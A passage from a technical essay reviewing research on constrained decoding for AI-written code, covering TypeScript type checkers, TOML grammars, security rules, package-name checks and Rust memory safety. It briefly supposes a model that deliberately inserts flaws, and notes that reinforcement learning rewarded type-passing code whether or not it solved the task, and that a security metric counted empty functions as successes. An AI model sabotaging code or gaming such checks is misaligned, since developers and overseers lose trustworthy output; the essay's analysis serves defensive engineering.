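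The trade-off was different for weaker models. At temperature 1.0, 87.6% of Gemma 2 2B's programs compiled with constraints, compared with 83.3% without them, but the model solved slightly fewer tasks. The constraints had mostly replaced programs that didn't compile with programs that compiled but were wrong.

### How an incomplete checker misleads a model

One HumanEval task asks for a count of the even and odd palindromes up to a given number, a palindrome being a number that reads the same in both directions. Without constraints, a model solved it by calling a helper function and defining the helper afterwards. In shortened form:

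```typescript
for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
  if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;
}
// ...
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean { /* ... */ }
```

This is valid TypeScript and a common way to arrange code, but the checker doesn't support calls to functions defined later. It accepted the letters `is` because the built-in function `isNaN` begins with them. It then blocked the rest of `isPalindrome`, so the model completed the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The model also defined a helper, `isN`, that the program never calls. The program compiled, but its count was useless. In other runs, the same forced choice led the model to repeat text until it hit a limit.

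Biagiola and colleagues call this effect incompleteness bias. Masking causes a related distortion even with a complete grammar, when the mask permits an opening whose usual continuations are invalid. Here the usual continuation was valid, and a complete checker would have accepted the program. The smaller allowed set is only part of the problem, because constrained decoding also kept the opening and forced an unlikely ending onto it. If the software had instead let the model finish, rejected the program and started again, a fresh attempt might have defined the helper first.

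This kind of conflict was common. Of 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that compiled, the checker rejected 982, or 23%. The researchers also measured how surprising the constrained programs were to the model that wrote them, using the average negative log-likelihood per token:

NLL = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave the token before any masking. A high NLL means the program consists of text the model would rarely write. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs had a significantly higher NLL on 22% of tasks, averaged over models, and a lower one on only 2%. Programs that timed out had by far the highest NLL. On tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without constraints, NLL did not differ meaningfully, which suggests that the damage is concentrated where the checker blocks code the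 model would normally write.

To describe the problem more generally, Biagiola and colleagues compare three sets: the programs the model is likely to write (M), those the constraints permit (C) and those that are valid in the target language (T). They define alignment as

|M ∩ C ∩ T| / |M ∪ C ∪ T|

so that it equals one if the three sets are identical. The formula is more useful as a picture than as a measurement, because these sets can be infinite and it counts a program nobody would write as heavily as a common one. The 23% rejection rate is more informative for a team choosing a checker, because it weights programs by how often the model produces them, and any team can measure it by running the checker on programs that already compile.

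Supporting the missing features would help, but it is difficult. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a checker can't enforce calls to functions defined later token by token without backtracking, because it may not be clear until much later whether the call is valid. A checker might get around this by accepting the call and preventing the program from ending until a matching function exists, much as the automaton already prevents a function from ending if it might not return a value. The checker would also have to infer each missing function's types from its calls, and do so consistently throughout the file.

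### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested the six models on the same 159 HumanEval tasks at temperature 1.0. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Unconstrained, Mündler and colleagues | Only failures constrained, Mündler and colleagues | Unconstrained, Biagiola and colleagues | Everything constrained, Biagiola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
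| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

The unconstrained scores agree to within three percentage points, so the disagreement comes from how the researchers applied the constraints. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints, then regenerated only those that failed to compile, this time with the type checker on. Biagiola and colleagues used the type checker for every program.

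The first design was meant to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript. It does this well for programs that compile, because a complete checker would accept every token of a valid program and leave it unchanged. The imitation is less accurate for programs that fail to compile, because the existing checker may block valid code before it reaches the mistake. The design gives a reasonable estimate of what complete type enforcement could achieve, but it can't show that the existing checker helps a team that leaves it on all the time. According to the second study, the existing checker doesn't help when used that way.

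The second study also does not show that type enforcement is harmful in itself. It tested one checker, which lacked certain features, with a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per program. A checker that accepted the 982 rejected programs might well have produced a different result.

A team could also use the first design as it stands, running the ordinary compiler and turning on the type checker only after a failure. The alternative would then be a second attempt without constraints, which the published comparison doesn't isolate. On HumanEval repairs, Qwen2.5 32B fixed 65.4% of the programs with only the compiler's message and 71.2% with type constraints, but the constrained figure again includes an extra attempt whenever the first repair failed to compile. That attempt could account for some of the six-point difference, so the benefit of constraints over ordinary retrying may be smaller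 than the headline results suggest, and possibly zero for some models.

### Training the model to fit the checker

A model can be trained to write more programs that pass the checker, which is useful when the checker can't be made to accept more of them. Biagiola and colleagues tried this with the weakest and strongest of the six models. For each model, they picked the tasks on which fewer than 10% of its programs had passed, about a quarter of each benchmark, and trained the model by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the checker and 0 for any other.

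On HumanEval, the share of programs generated without constraints that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%. The table shows functional correctness (%) at temperature 0.1 before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0 → 32.1 | 35.7 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9 → 46.6 | 50.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3 → 77.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 |
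| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1 → 76.3 | 79.5 → 80.1 |

Training recovered about half of the performance Qwen had lost on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap closed because unconstrained generation got worse. The reward is a likely reason, since a program that passes the type check earns it whether or not it solves the task. The improvements are probably overstated, because the training and test tasks came from the same benchmarks. Even after training, constrained generation at best equalled unconstrained generation.

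### A complete grammar and some deliberately incomplete ones

TypeScript is too complicated for anyone to vary a checker's completeness in a controlled way. Biagiola and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with TOML, a simple format for configuration files with lines such as `port = 8080`. They wrote a grammar that accepts every syntactically valid TOML file, then made versions that each forbid one feature not needed to express the content. Three models wrote 100 files ten times each, and the table shows the percentage that matched the reference solution exactly.

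| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys (`a.b = 1`) | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces anywhere | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal and made no difference to the largest. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did not hurt performance, although each restriction excludes an enormous number of valid files. Forbidding the optional space before the equals sign reduced the 80B model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. People nearly always include that space, so the rule interferes with almost every line.

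The last two rows also show that a stricter rule isn't necessarily more harmful. The rule in the second-to-last row forbids all optional spaces, including the one before `=`, so it is stricter than the rule in the last row, yet two of the three models did better under it. Qwen2.5 32B's results barely changed under the rule that ruined the larger model's. The harm depends on what the model does after a token is blocked, which is hard to predict from the grammar.

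The fall to 1.9% came mostly from unfinished files. Under that rule, the 80B model exceeded the 60-second limit on 86.5% of files and ran out of tokens on another 10.6%. It had already exceeded the time limit on 8.3% of files without the constraint, so a longer limit might have allowed it to finish some of the files that timed out. The small model's failures are less ambiguous, since 62.5% of its files reached the 512-token limit.

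Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness before completeness, because only a sound checker guarantees that finished code follows the rules. But their results suggest that completeness matters more for a team that compiles the finished program anyway. The TOML grammar was unsound, since it allowed a file to define the same key twice, which TOML forbids, yet it helped or did no harm. The TypeScript checker was designed to be sound, and it made results worse. If a compiler will check the finished program, the checks during generation can let some mistakes through, but blocking valid code is harmful.

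### A language small enough to check completely

Li and colleagues at Netflix avoided the gap between checker and language by designing their language, sLua, to suit the checker. sLua is a strictly typed, reduced version of Lua, a scripting language used in many video games. A program must state each variable's type before its value, so the checker usually knows which type to expect. sLua has no recursive function calls, no data structures that grow and no comments.

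Li and colleagues' checker is a tree of small parsers, each responsible for one construct, such as a text expression or a function call. When a parser starts, the software fills its grammar with the names and types currently in scope. If the unfinished program could continue in several ways, the tree has a branch for each, and the software removes a branch as soon as the next piece of text contradicts it. The researchers say the method is sound and complete for sLua, meaning that it blocks every invalid program during generation and leaves every valid one possible.

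They used it to create new abilities for characters in a dungeon game while the game is running, when no programmer can correct mistakes. A type check alone wouldn't prevent an endless loop or an access to a missing object, so they also limited how many times a loop can run, capped how deeply game events can trigger one another, and designed the game's 55 functions so that scripts never receive a missing object. With these limits, they prove that every successfully generated script terminates and runs without errors in the game engine. This property is much stronger than type correctness, and Rice's theorem implies that no automatic checker could decide exactly which programs in a general-purpose language have it. However, a script can run without errors and still create an ability that makes a monster unbeatable.

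In Li and colleagues' experiment, each method generated a set of four abilities, with up to four accompanying effects, 80 times. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B succeeded more often with the constraints than without them, and more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, which ran without them. The constrained model failed only when it didn't finish within 1,500 tokens. But when each method had a chance to correct failed code, Claude produced more sets in the highest quality band, 38 compared with 33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also assigned the quality scores, so they may be biased towards its own output. The constraints reduced generation speed from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second.

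A complete checker for a new language doesn't make up for the model's unfamiliarity with it. The model had seen a great deal of Lua but no sLua, so Li and colleagues described sLua in the prompt and supplied 14 handwritten examples. The endless outputs suggest that this wasn't always enough, and Li and colleagues attribute those outputs to the same distortion that affects other constrained methods.

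ChopChop, a framework Nagy and colleagues presented in 2026, is intended to make strong constraints less dependent on one language. Biagiola and colleagues describe it as a general way to make a model's output follow semantic properties, meaning rules about what code means rather than how it looks. A shared framework could reduce the work of building each checker, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between soundness and completeness. Biagiola and colleagues, citing the ChopChop work, consider this trade-off unavoidable for languages with complex type systems.

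### How the benefit depends on the model

Type constraints help only when a model would otherwise break the rules and can solve the task once the error is prevented. A model that makes more type errors tends to be less able to solve the task. In the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, each model made 1,020 attempts at writing functions across the two benchmarks. Type constraints turned 99 of Gemma 2 2B's failures into programs that compiled, but the reported scores imply that only about 15 of them were correct. For Qwen2.5 32B, the constraints made 21 more programs compile, of which 15 were correct. The share of correct programs rose by about 1.5 percentage points for both models, even though Gemma had more errors to fix, because Qwen usually solved the task once its errors were fixed.

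As models improve, they make fewer errors that constraints could prevent. On HumanEval, only 2.7% of Qwen2.5 32B's attempts failed to compile, so even perfect type enforcement could add at most 2.7 percentage points. In the TOML results, the 80B model made syntax mistakes in only 0.2% of files, excluding those that timed out, and the complete grammar couldn't improve on that. The remaining mistakes may also be of a kind that constraints can't catch. Of the 102 invalid files that Qwen2.5 32B wrote without constraints, 66 contained conflicting keys, which the grammar couldn't detect.

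None of these experiments applied type constraints to a frontier model. The six models in the TypeScript studies date from 2023 and 2024, the largest model in the TOML test has 80 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested only without constraints. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained functions. Biagiola and colleagues note that the existing checkers can't handle whole repositories because they don't support features such as user-defined classes. A current coding agent writing TypeScript can run the real compiler and correct its own errors, and these studies give little reason to expect that type constraints would make its code more correct. At most, the constraints would probably reduce the number of correction rounds.

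The case is stronger for languages that are rare in models' training data. In early 2025, Mündler and colleagues cited a benchmark of difficult tasks on which 27% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs in Rust, a language with unusually strict type rules, failed to compile. In OCaml and Haskell, which are scarce in training data, all the models tested failed 40–60% of the time. Newer models have surely improved on those figures, but a company's own DSL may be absent from any model's training data. Such a DSL is also more likely to be small enough for a complete checker.

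## Keeping security flaws out of generated code

Results from BaxBench and SusVibes show that vulnerable code often compiles and passes its tests, so grammars and type rules do little to prevent it. Kadam reports that most of the agents' working solutions in the original SusVibes study were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. Kadam also found that security improves with general capability across thirteen current models.

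Other studies give quite different rates. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites one in which models wrote vulnerable Python between 9.8% and 42.1% of the time. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on 1,140 Python tasks. Its programs passed every test on 60.4% of the tasks, but only 37.7% both passed and drew no warning from any of three security scanners. More than a third of the working programs therefore drew at least one warning.

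Part of the variation comes from the measuring method. BaxBench attacks the generated code, and a successful attack proves that a flaw exists. Most studies instead use static analysers, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. These tools are easy to run and cover many kinds of flaw, but they raise false alarms and miss real problems.

### Why an unfinished program is hard to judge

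Suppose the shop asks a model for a page on which customers look up an order. The model has written two lines:

```python
order_no = request.args["order"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_no
```

The second line pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command. A customer who types `1182 OR 1=1` would get every order in the table. This is an injection attack, but the fragment isn't vulnerable yet. The next line could reject anything except digits before the query runs:

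```python
if not order_no.isdigit(): abort(400)
```

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) argues against enforcing security token by token. An unfinished fragment of code can still grow into a secure program, so a complete engine has to allow it. Livshits repeats this argument.

The engine could block the code no earlier than `db.execute(query)`, the call that runs the command. To detect the danger, it would have to trace, in an unfinished program, where the text came from and which checks it had passed. It could still be wrong, because a function in another file might check every order number first. Blocking the call would also come after the model had written two lines leading up to it, and masking tends to produce strange endings in such cases.

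A stricter rule avoids most of this. The shop could require that the first argument of `db.execute` is fixed text, with the customer's input in a separate argument:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_no,))
```

The database then treats the order number as a value and never as part of the command. An engine can enforce the rule by looking at the call alone, and Python's type checkers support a similar rule through the `LiteralString` type. However, the rule also blocks safe programs that assemble a query from checked parts, such as a search page that adds a condition for each filter the customer selects.

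Many security properties cannot be checked by looking at a single line of code. A shop's order lookup page might run a safe query and then show the order to anyone who asks for it. The line `return order` doesn't show that the program should have checked who the customer is, and only the shop's own rules determine who may see what.

### CodeGuard+ and its rules for each task

Fu and colleagues specified in advance what secure code for a task would contain. Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python and covers 34 entries of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. For each task, they wrote rules by hand that require or forbid specific text in the code. For example, a program that formats numbers into a fixed amount of memory has to use `snprintf`, which takes a maximum length, instead of `sprintf`, which can write past the end.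 A program that reads a list at a position the user supplies has to contain a check such as `if (i >= 0 && i < size)`.

The software that enforces these rules uses beam sampling, which builds several partial programs in parallel. At each step it extends them with tokens the model picks and with tokens that advance a required phrase, and it avoids tokens that would lead to a forbidden phrase. It then keeps likely candidates at different stages of completing the required phrases, so that it doesn't discard a program just because the model gives a required phrase a low probability. The method doesn't always produce a program that follows the rules, so the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per task to collect ten that did.

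The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, as percentages of programs. The warnings come from two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar.

| Method | Works (pass@1) | Works, no warning | Works, but draws a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 74.4 | 46.5 | 27.8 |
| Beam sampling | 82.2 | 49.9 | 32.3 |
| Beam sampling with rules | 72.2 | 58.5 | 13.7 |

The rules more than halved the share of programs that worked but looked insecure. They also lowered pass@1 by ten percentage points compared with beam sampling, but only two compared with ordinary sampling. For CodeGen-2.7B, a weaker model, pass@1 barely fell (61.4% to 61.1%), and the share of working programs without warnings rose from 33.8% to 51.3%.

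A required phrase doesn't make a program secure. The model can still call `snprintf` with the wrong length, or use a piece of memory before checking that it is valid. Such constraints also work only for cases that someone has defined in advance, as Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing the constraints, but a developer who can name the right function for every task has already done much of the security work.

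Dai and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they applied the method to two other sets of Python tasks, 2,341 in all. They had no handwritten rules for these tasks, so they let each model write the code without rules, scanned it, and chose rules to match the weaknesses the scanners reported. The rules were thus based on mistakes each model had already made on the same tasks, information a developer with a new task wouldn't have. On the first set, the share of programs that worked and drew no warning rose for CodeLlama and Mistral but fell for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. On the second, nearly all combinations of model and security method failed to raise this share, but the tasks were so hard that there was little room for improvement. GPT-4o solved under 9%.

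To see how code became "secure", they also inspected 31 DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked but were insecure, and that became "secure" but stopped working once the CodeGuard+ method was on. In about two thirds of them, the vulnerable code had disappeared. One program consisted of its import lines and the first line of a function. An empty function triggers no warnings, so a study that measures security and correctness on separate sets of tasks would count it as a success.

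Kadam's comparison from October 2026 suggests that the problem also affects newer models and other methods. It tested 66 techniques for improving code quality, including security, on Gemma 4 31B. The baseline generated several programs and kept the one that ranked best, based partly on a static analyser's results. Only one technique beat this baseline on its main goal by more than the margin of error, and one success in 66 could be due to chance. Security techniques reduced warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

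### What the scanners miss

Most of these results depend on static analysers, and the analysers disagree widely. Dai and colleagues ran three of them on the same programs, written by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained for security. CodeQL found no flaw in 99% of the programs, Bandit in 75% and Bearer in 65%.

They then checked a sample of programs by hand. The table covers 42 programs, half of which had a real flaw, and includes two language models used as checkers.

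| Checker | Flawed programs found (of 21) | False alarms (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL, which most earlier studies had relied on, missed 19 of the 21 flawed programs. Llama flagged every program in the sample, so its warnings can't help a developer tell flawed programs from safe ones. The sample is small and comes from one model with one security method, and newer language models are probably better checkers. But the results are bad enough to cast doubt on any security rate measured with a single scanner.

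Analysers can give opposite results on whether a method helps. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) examined C and C++ code from ten models. When the models were instructed to write securely, the number of weakness types found by CodeQL fell from 37 to 29, but the number found by Snyk Code rose from 10 to 12. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a program in which CodeQL reported a minor problem with a variable but missed a flaw, found by Amazon's CodeGuru, that could let an attacker exhaust the computer's resources. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) adds that static analysis has difficulty finding some of the 25 weaknesses that the CWE list ranks as most dangerous.

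A scanner is thus neither a sound nor a complete restriction. Scanners catch many careless mistakes, and running several takes little effort. But code that an agent has revised until the warnings stop may still be insecure.

### Livshits's case for constraints during generation

Livshits considers this weakness fundamental. Many teams have one AI system write the code, a second check it and perhaps a third attack it, which he calls fighting fire with fire. Serious vulnerabilities tend to lie behind rare chains of conditions, such as an unusual error followed by an unlucky delay. A large program has far too many of these chains to check, so a defender with a fixed budget checks only some of them, and must do so without disrupting the live system. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes. If the defender's tools find nothing, there may still be a vulnerability in a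 part they didn't check. Livshits adds that next year's models may be able to break code that withstands today's.

He concludes that security needs hard constraints on what code the model can produce. For example, the code must check every access to a list so that the program can't read past the end, and clean all text before putting it into a web page so that an attacker can't plant a script there. He prefers this to formal verification because developers who accept whatever the AI suggests are unlikely to review specifications carefully.

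Because an unfinished program is hard to judge, Livshits favours diffusion models, which draft a whole program and refine it over many steps, so a checker can examine a complete draft at each step. He also argues that most security fixes are local. In PatchDB, a collection of real fixes, most change only one or two lines, so software could repair the vulnerable part of a draft without changing the rest.

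The argument against probabilistic checking is persuasive, but it doesn't favor diffusion models in particular. Compilers for many languages already insert checks on list accesses, and common web frameworks sanitize text by default, whatever kind of model wrote the program. A checker that can evaluate a complete draft can also reject a finished program, which gives the same guarantee. Diffusion might make repairs more efficient or more successful, but the guarantee would still depend on a sound checker.

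Livshits reports no experiment of his own, and an early experiment by Fu and colleagues had discouraging results. They adapted MuCoLa, a method that adjusts all tokens of a text together, to write code with StarCoder2-3B. Only 46.1% of the programs worked, compared with 70.8% when they enforced the same rules through beam sampling. MuCoLa had trouble with rules that span many tokens and with small differences in punctuation, such as `[` instead of `(`. However, StarCoder2 is an ordinary left-to-right model, so the experiment did not test diffusion models.

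### Constrained diffusion in practice

Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*. Their diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions. At each step it drafts a token for every position, keeps some of those tokens and leaves the other positions blank for later steps. In the order example, the draft would show both the query and any check on the order number, so an analyser could tell whether the check comes first.

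A static analyser checks the draft at selected steps. For each suspected flaw, it reports the location, whether code needs replacing or something is missing, and a hint for the repair. The software blanks out the code to be replaced, or inserts blank positions where a check is missing, and adds the hint to the prompt. The model fills in the blanks during its remaining steps.

The table shows the percentage of programs that were both working and secure on two benchmarks for Dream-Coder 7B, a diffusion model, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a left-to-right model of similar size.

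| Method | CWEval | LLMSecEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Diffusion model, analyser during generation | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| Left-to-right model alone | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Left-to-right model, rewrite after the analyser's report | 39.8 | 26.0 |

The analyser nearly tripled the diffusion model's score on CWEval. An ordinary left-to-right model that received a report and rewrote its program still scored higher on both benchmarks, though it also started from a higher level. The two models' gains on CWEval were similar, at 22 and 19 percentage points. The size of the corrections supports Livshits's point about local fixes. A typical correction on CWEval changed 12 tokens in the diffusion model's program, compared with 113 in the left-to-right model's. The extra analysis slowed the diffusion model by only 2–6%.

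None of this is a hard constraint. Even with the analyser running during generation, only 41.7% of the diffusion model's programs on CWEval passed the benchmark's security checks. The analyser can miss flaws, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, and the model can fail to repair those it finds. Grammar constraints are hard constraints, but they did little to make diffusion models' programs work. On a set of C++ tasks, they raised the share of Dream 7B's programs that compiled from 40.2% to 70.7%, but the share that worked rose only from 10.4% to 11.0%.

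### Steering the model and letting it revise

Two other methods from 2026 draw on what the model has already learned about security. Wendlinger and colleagues collected pairs of secure and insecure snippets, recorded the model's activations on each, and subtracted the average for the insecure snippets from the average for the secure ones. During generation, they add a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer, which makes secure code more likely. They report that the activations often reflect a flaw while the model is writing it, and that their method outperforms earlier ones on several benchmarks.

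In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a left-to-right model on about 1,000 real vulnerability fixes in C and C++ so that it can revise code it has already written. When the model detects a flaw, it writes a special token, quotes the faulty passage and writes a replacement, and a separate program makes the change. Constrained decoding ensures that the quotation matches the existing text. The flawed line therefore does not stay in place and influence everything after it, as it would in ordinary generation. The paper reports that the method matches or beats recent alternatives on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta.

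Both methods change how likely a model is to write a given program, but they don't rule any program out. They may well reduce careless mistakes with little overhead, and a team can combine them with scanners and stricter rules. They don't protect against a model that inserts a flaw on purpose, because they rely on the model to detect the flaw or respond to the steering.

### Allowing only packages that exist

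A few security rules, such as recommending only software packages that exist, are simple enough to enforce completely while the model writes. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 16 models in which 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented, under 205,474 different names. Models tend to repeat some of these names, so an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of them and wait for somebody to install it.

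PackMonitor applies constrained decoding to the package names in `pip install` commands, the usual way to install Python packages. A parser follows the model's output without restricting explanations or ordinary code. When an install command begins, the software blocks every token that can't continue one of the 706,618 names in PyPI, Python's public package registry. The model can end a name only when it matches a complete name on the list. Because the list is finite, the check can be sound and complete with respect to it.

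In a test with 1,000 requests, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B invented 155 of the 1,847 packages it recommended without PackMonitor. With PackMonitor, it recommended 1,648 packages and invented none. The other four models tested also stopped inventing packages. Generation took 7–28% longer, but HumanEval scores didn't change, as expected, since its exercises ask for functions rather than install commands. When DeepSeek-Coder was instead trained on examples without invented packages, it still invented 2.66% of its packages on a different benchmark, and its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

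An existing package can still be the wrong one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model recommends `google-protobuf`, although the package is called `protobuf`. If the model has already written `google-p`, the mask might lead it to `google-pasta`, a real package for a different purpose. The type checker that turned `isPalindrome` into `isNaN` caused the same kind of error. Because the experiments count every existing package as valid, they don't measure how often this happens.

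PackMonitor also gives less protection against attackers than a reader might infer from the zero. Nobody can install a package that doesn't exist, so an invented name is harmless until an attacker registers it. PackMonitor will then allow the package once the list is updated, and Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates to include new packages. The method does help if the list is older than the attack, or if a user follows the model's advice weeks later, when an attacker has had time to register the name. It doesn't help against an established package whose owner adds malicious code, or against an old version with a known flaw.

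PackMonitor can also use a list of packages that a company has reviewed, which would be much safer. However, the tested version checks only install commands in chat answers, and a coding agent can also add a package through a configuration file. The company can cover both routes by making its computers install packages only from a private registry of approved ones. This control works equally well whether a person or a malicious model wrote the code.

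### What a memory-safe compiler removes

Memory errors are the one large class of security flaw that a compiler can almost eliminate. They occur when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as memory past the end of a list or memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what is stored there can sometimes take over the program. C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent these errors.

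Rust, a language designed as a safer alternative, gives every value exactly one owner and releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow the value, either through any number of read-only references or through a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlast the value. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, and it rejects this one:

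```rust
fn main() {
    let order = String::from("order 1182");
    drop(order);
    println!("{order}");
}
```

The third line passes the text to `drop`, which becomes its owner and releases the memory. The fourth line tries to print the text, and the compiler reports that `order` no longer owns a value. An equivalent C program can compile and print whatever now occupies that memory.

Ownership rules can't prevent every access past the end of a list, because the position may come from a customer while the program is running. Rust therefore checks such accesses at run time and stops the program if the position is out of range. Livshits wants this check in all generated code, and it requires no change to how the model writes. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't use an out-of-range access to read or overwrite other data.

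Field data suggest that memory-safe languages have a large benefit. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, and Google later gave a similar figure for serious bugs in Chrome. Google moved most new Android code to memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In 2025, Google estimated that Android's Rust code had 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, and researchers have had less time to examine the newer code, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The figures describe code written largely by people, but the compiler applies the same rules to code written by a model.

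The benefit depends on the language a team would otherwise use. Python, Java, JavaScript and Go already prevent most memory errors, so the shop would gain little memory safety by rewriting its refund function in Rust. BaxBench's server programs use Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust, all of which are normally memory-safe, yet many of the attacks still succeeded.

Rust accepts the injection flaw from the order page just as readily as Python does:

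```rust
let query = format!("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_no}");
```

The Rust compiler also accepts a web page that shows any order to any customer, and a refund function that allows refunds for 300 days instead of 30. Deleting every file in a folder takes one call to Rust's standard library, and that call counts as safe in Rust because it causes no memory error. Preventing that kind of damage requires limits on what the running program may do.

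### The escape through unsafe code

Some programs need operations that Rust's compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Programmers can put these in a block marked `unsafe`, where they take responsibility for rules that the compiler normally enforces. A model that repeatedly fails the ownership check can use such a block to get its program to compile, but the memory error may remain. A mistake inside the block can corrupt data anywhere in the program.

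The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks in a Rust project's own code, but the libraries it uses can still contain them. This is a good safeguard against a careless author. A malicious author can instead include a script that runs during compilation with the developer's permissions, so the attack may finish before there is a program to check. The safeguard also depends on the compiler working correctly. In 2024, a demonstration called cve-rs used a long-standing compiler bug to produce memory errors without any unsafe blocks.

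Unsafe blocks are especially tempting when a large program is being translated into Rust. In July 2026, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was ported from Zig to Rust with AI assistance. In Zig, the programmer decides when to release memory. A line-by-line translation of such code can have many unsafe blocks and much the same memory risks as the original. To benefit fully from Rust, a port has to reorganise the data so that the compiler can track what owns each value.

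Some unsafe code is unavoidable in a program like Bun, because it runs JavaScript with JavaScriptCore, an engine written mainly in C++, and Rust can't verify what C++ code does. The amount of unsafe code outside calls into C++ is a better measure of how much memory safety a port has gained than the number of lines now in Rust. Passing the old tests is even weaker evidence, because they mostly check that the new program behaves like the old one, which passed them despite its memory errors.

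## Domain models and domain-specific languages

The Rust compiler accepts a program that deletes every file in a folder, but nobody can write such a program in a language that can only describe refunds. Advocates of domain-specific languages for AI-generated code tend to emphasise instead that models make fewer mistakes in a small language than in a general-purpose one.

### Why a small language might make models more reliable

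In *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), Unmesh Joshi, a software developer who teaches distributed systems, argues that DSLs make LLMs more reliable. Java offers many valid ways to express the same intention, and a model has to choose among them every time. A DSL's designers have already made most of these choices, so the model has fewer to get wrong. A few examples in the prompt are usually enough to teach it the syntax. Joshi points out that models readily turn plain requests into PlantUML diagrams, SQL queries and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines.

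A DSL also usually comes with a parser or type checker that reports errors in the field's own terms, and an agent can use these messages to correct its program without human help. The finished program is short, and a reviewer who knows the field can read it as a description of what should happen. In Joshi's experience, people often end up maintaining this program rather than the prompt that produced it.

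He limits the claim to languages small enough to convey with a few examples, and he notes that somebody has to design the language and then maintain it. The training data of leading models also includes plenty of PlantUML and Java in the style he uses. His experience therefore shows little about how well a smaller model would handle an entirely new language, and he leaves that question open.

### One test in plain Java and in a DSL

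Joshi's main example is Tickloom, a framework he built for writing and testing distributed systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Bugs in such systems often appear only under a rare combination of message delays, pauses and clock errors. A model that writes such a system in ordinary Java has to choose how to handle threads, networking and timing, and each choice adds combinations to check. Tickloom fixes these choices in advance, so the model has to write only the rules for how servers respond to messages. Each server runs in a single thread, time advances in ticks, and every tick handles the network, the messages, the server's own logic and the storage in the same order.

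One of Joshi's tests has three servers, called Athens, Byzantium and Cyrene, which keep whichever value has the latest timestamp. Athens's clock shows 1000 and Byzantium's shows 2000. Bob writes "B" through Byzantium, and then Alice writes "A" through Athens. The servers discard Alice's value because its timestamp is older, although she wrote last, so a reader gets "B".

The plain Java version first builds the cluster, waits for the servers to start, sets their clocks and connects three clients. The main part then looks roughly like this, with `bytes` and `text` standing in for longer conversion calls:

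```java
var bobWrite = bob.set(bytes(KEY), bytes("B"));
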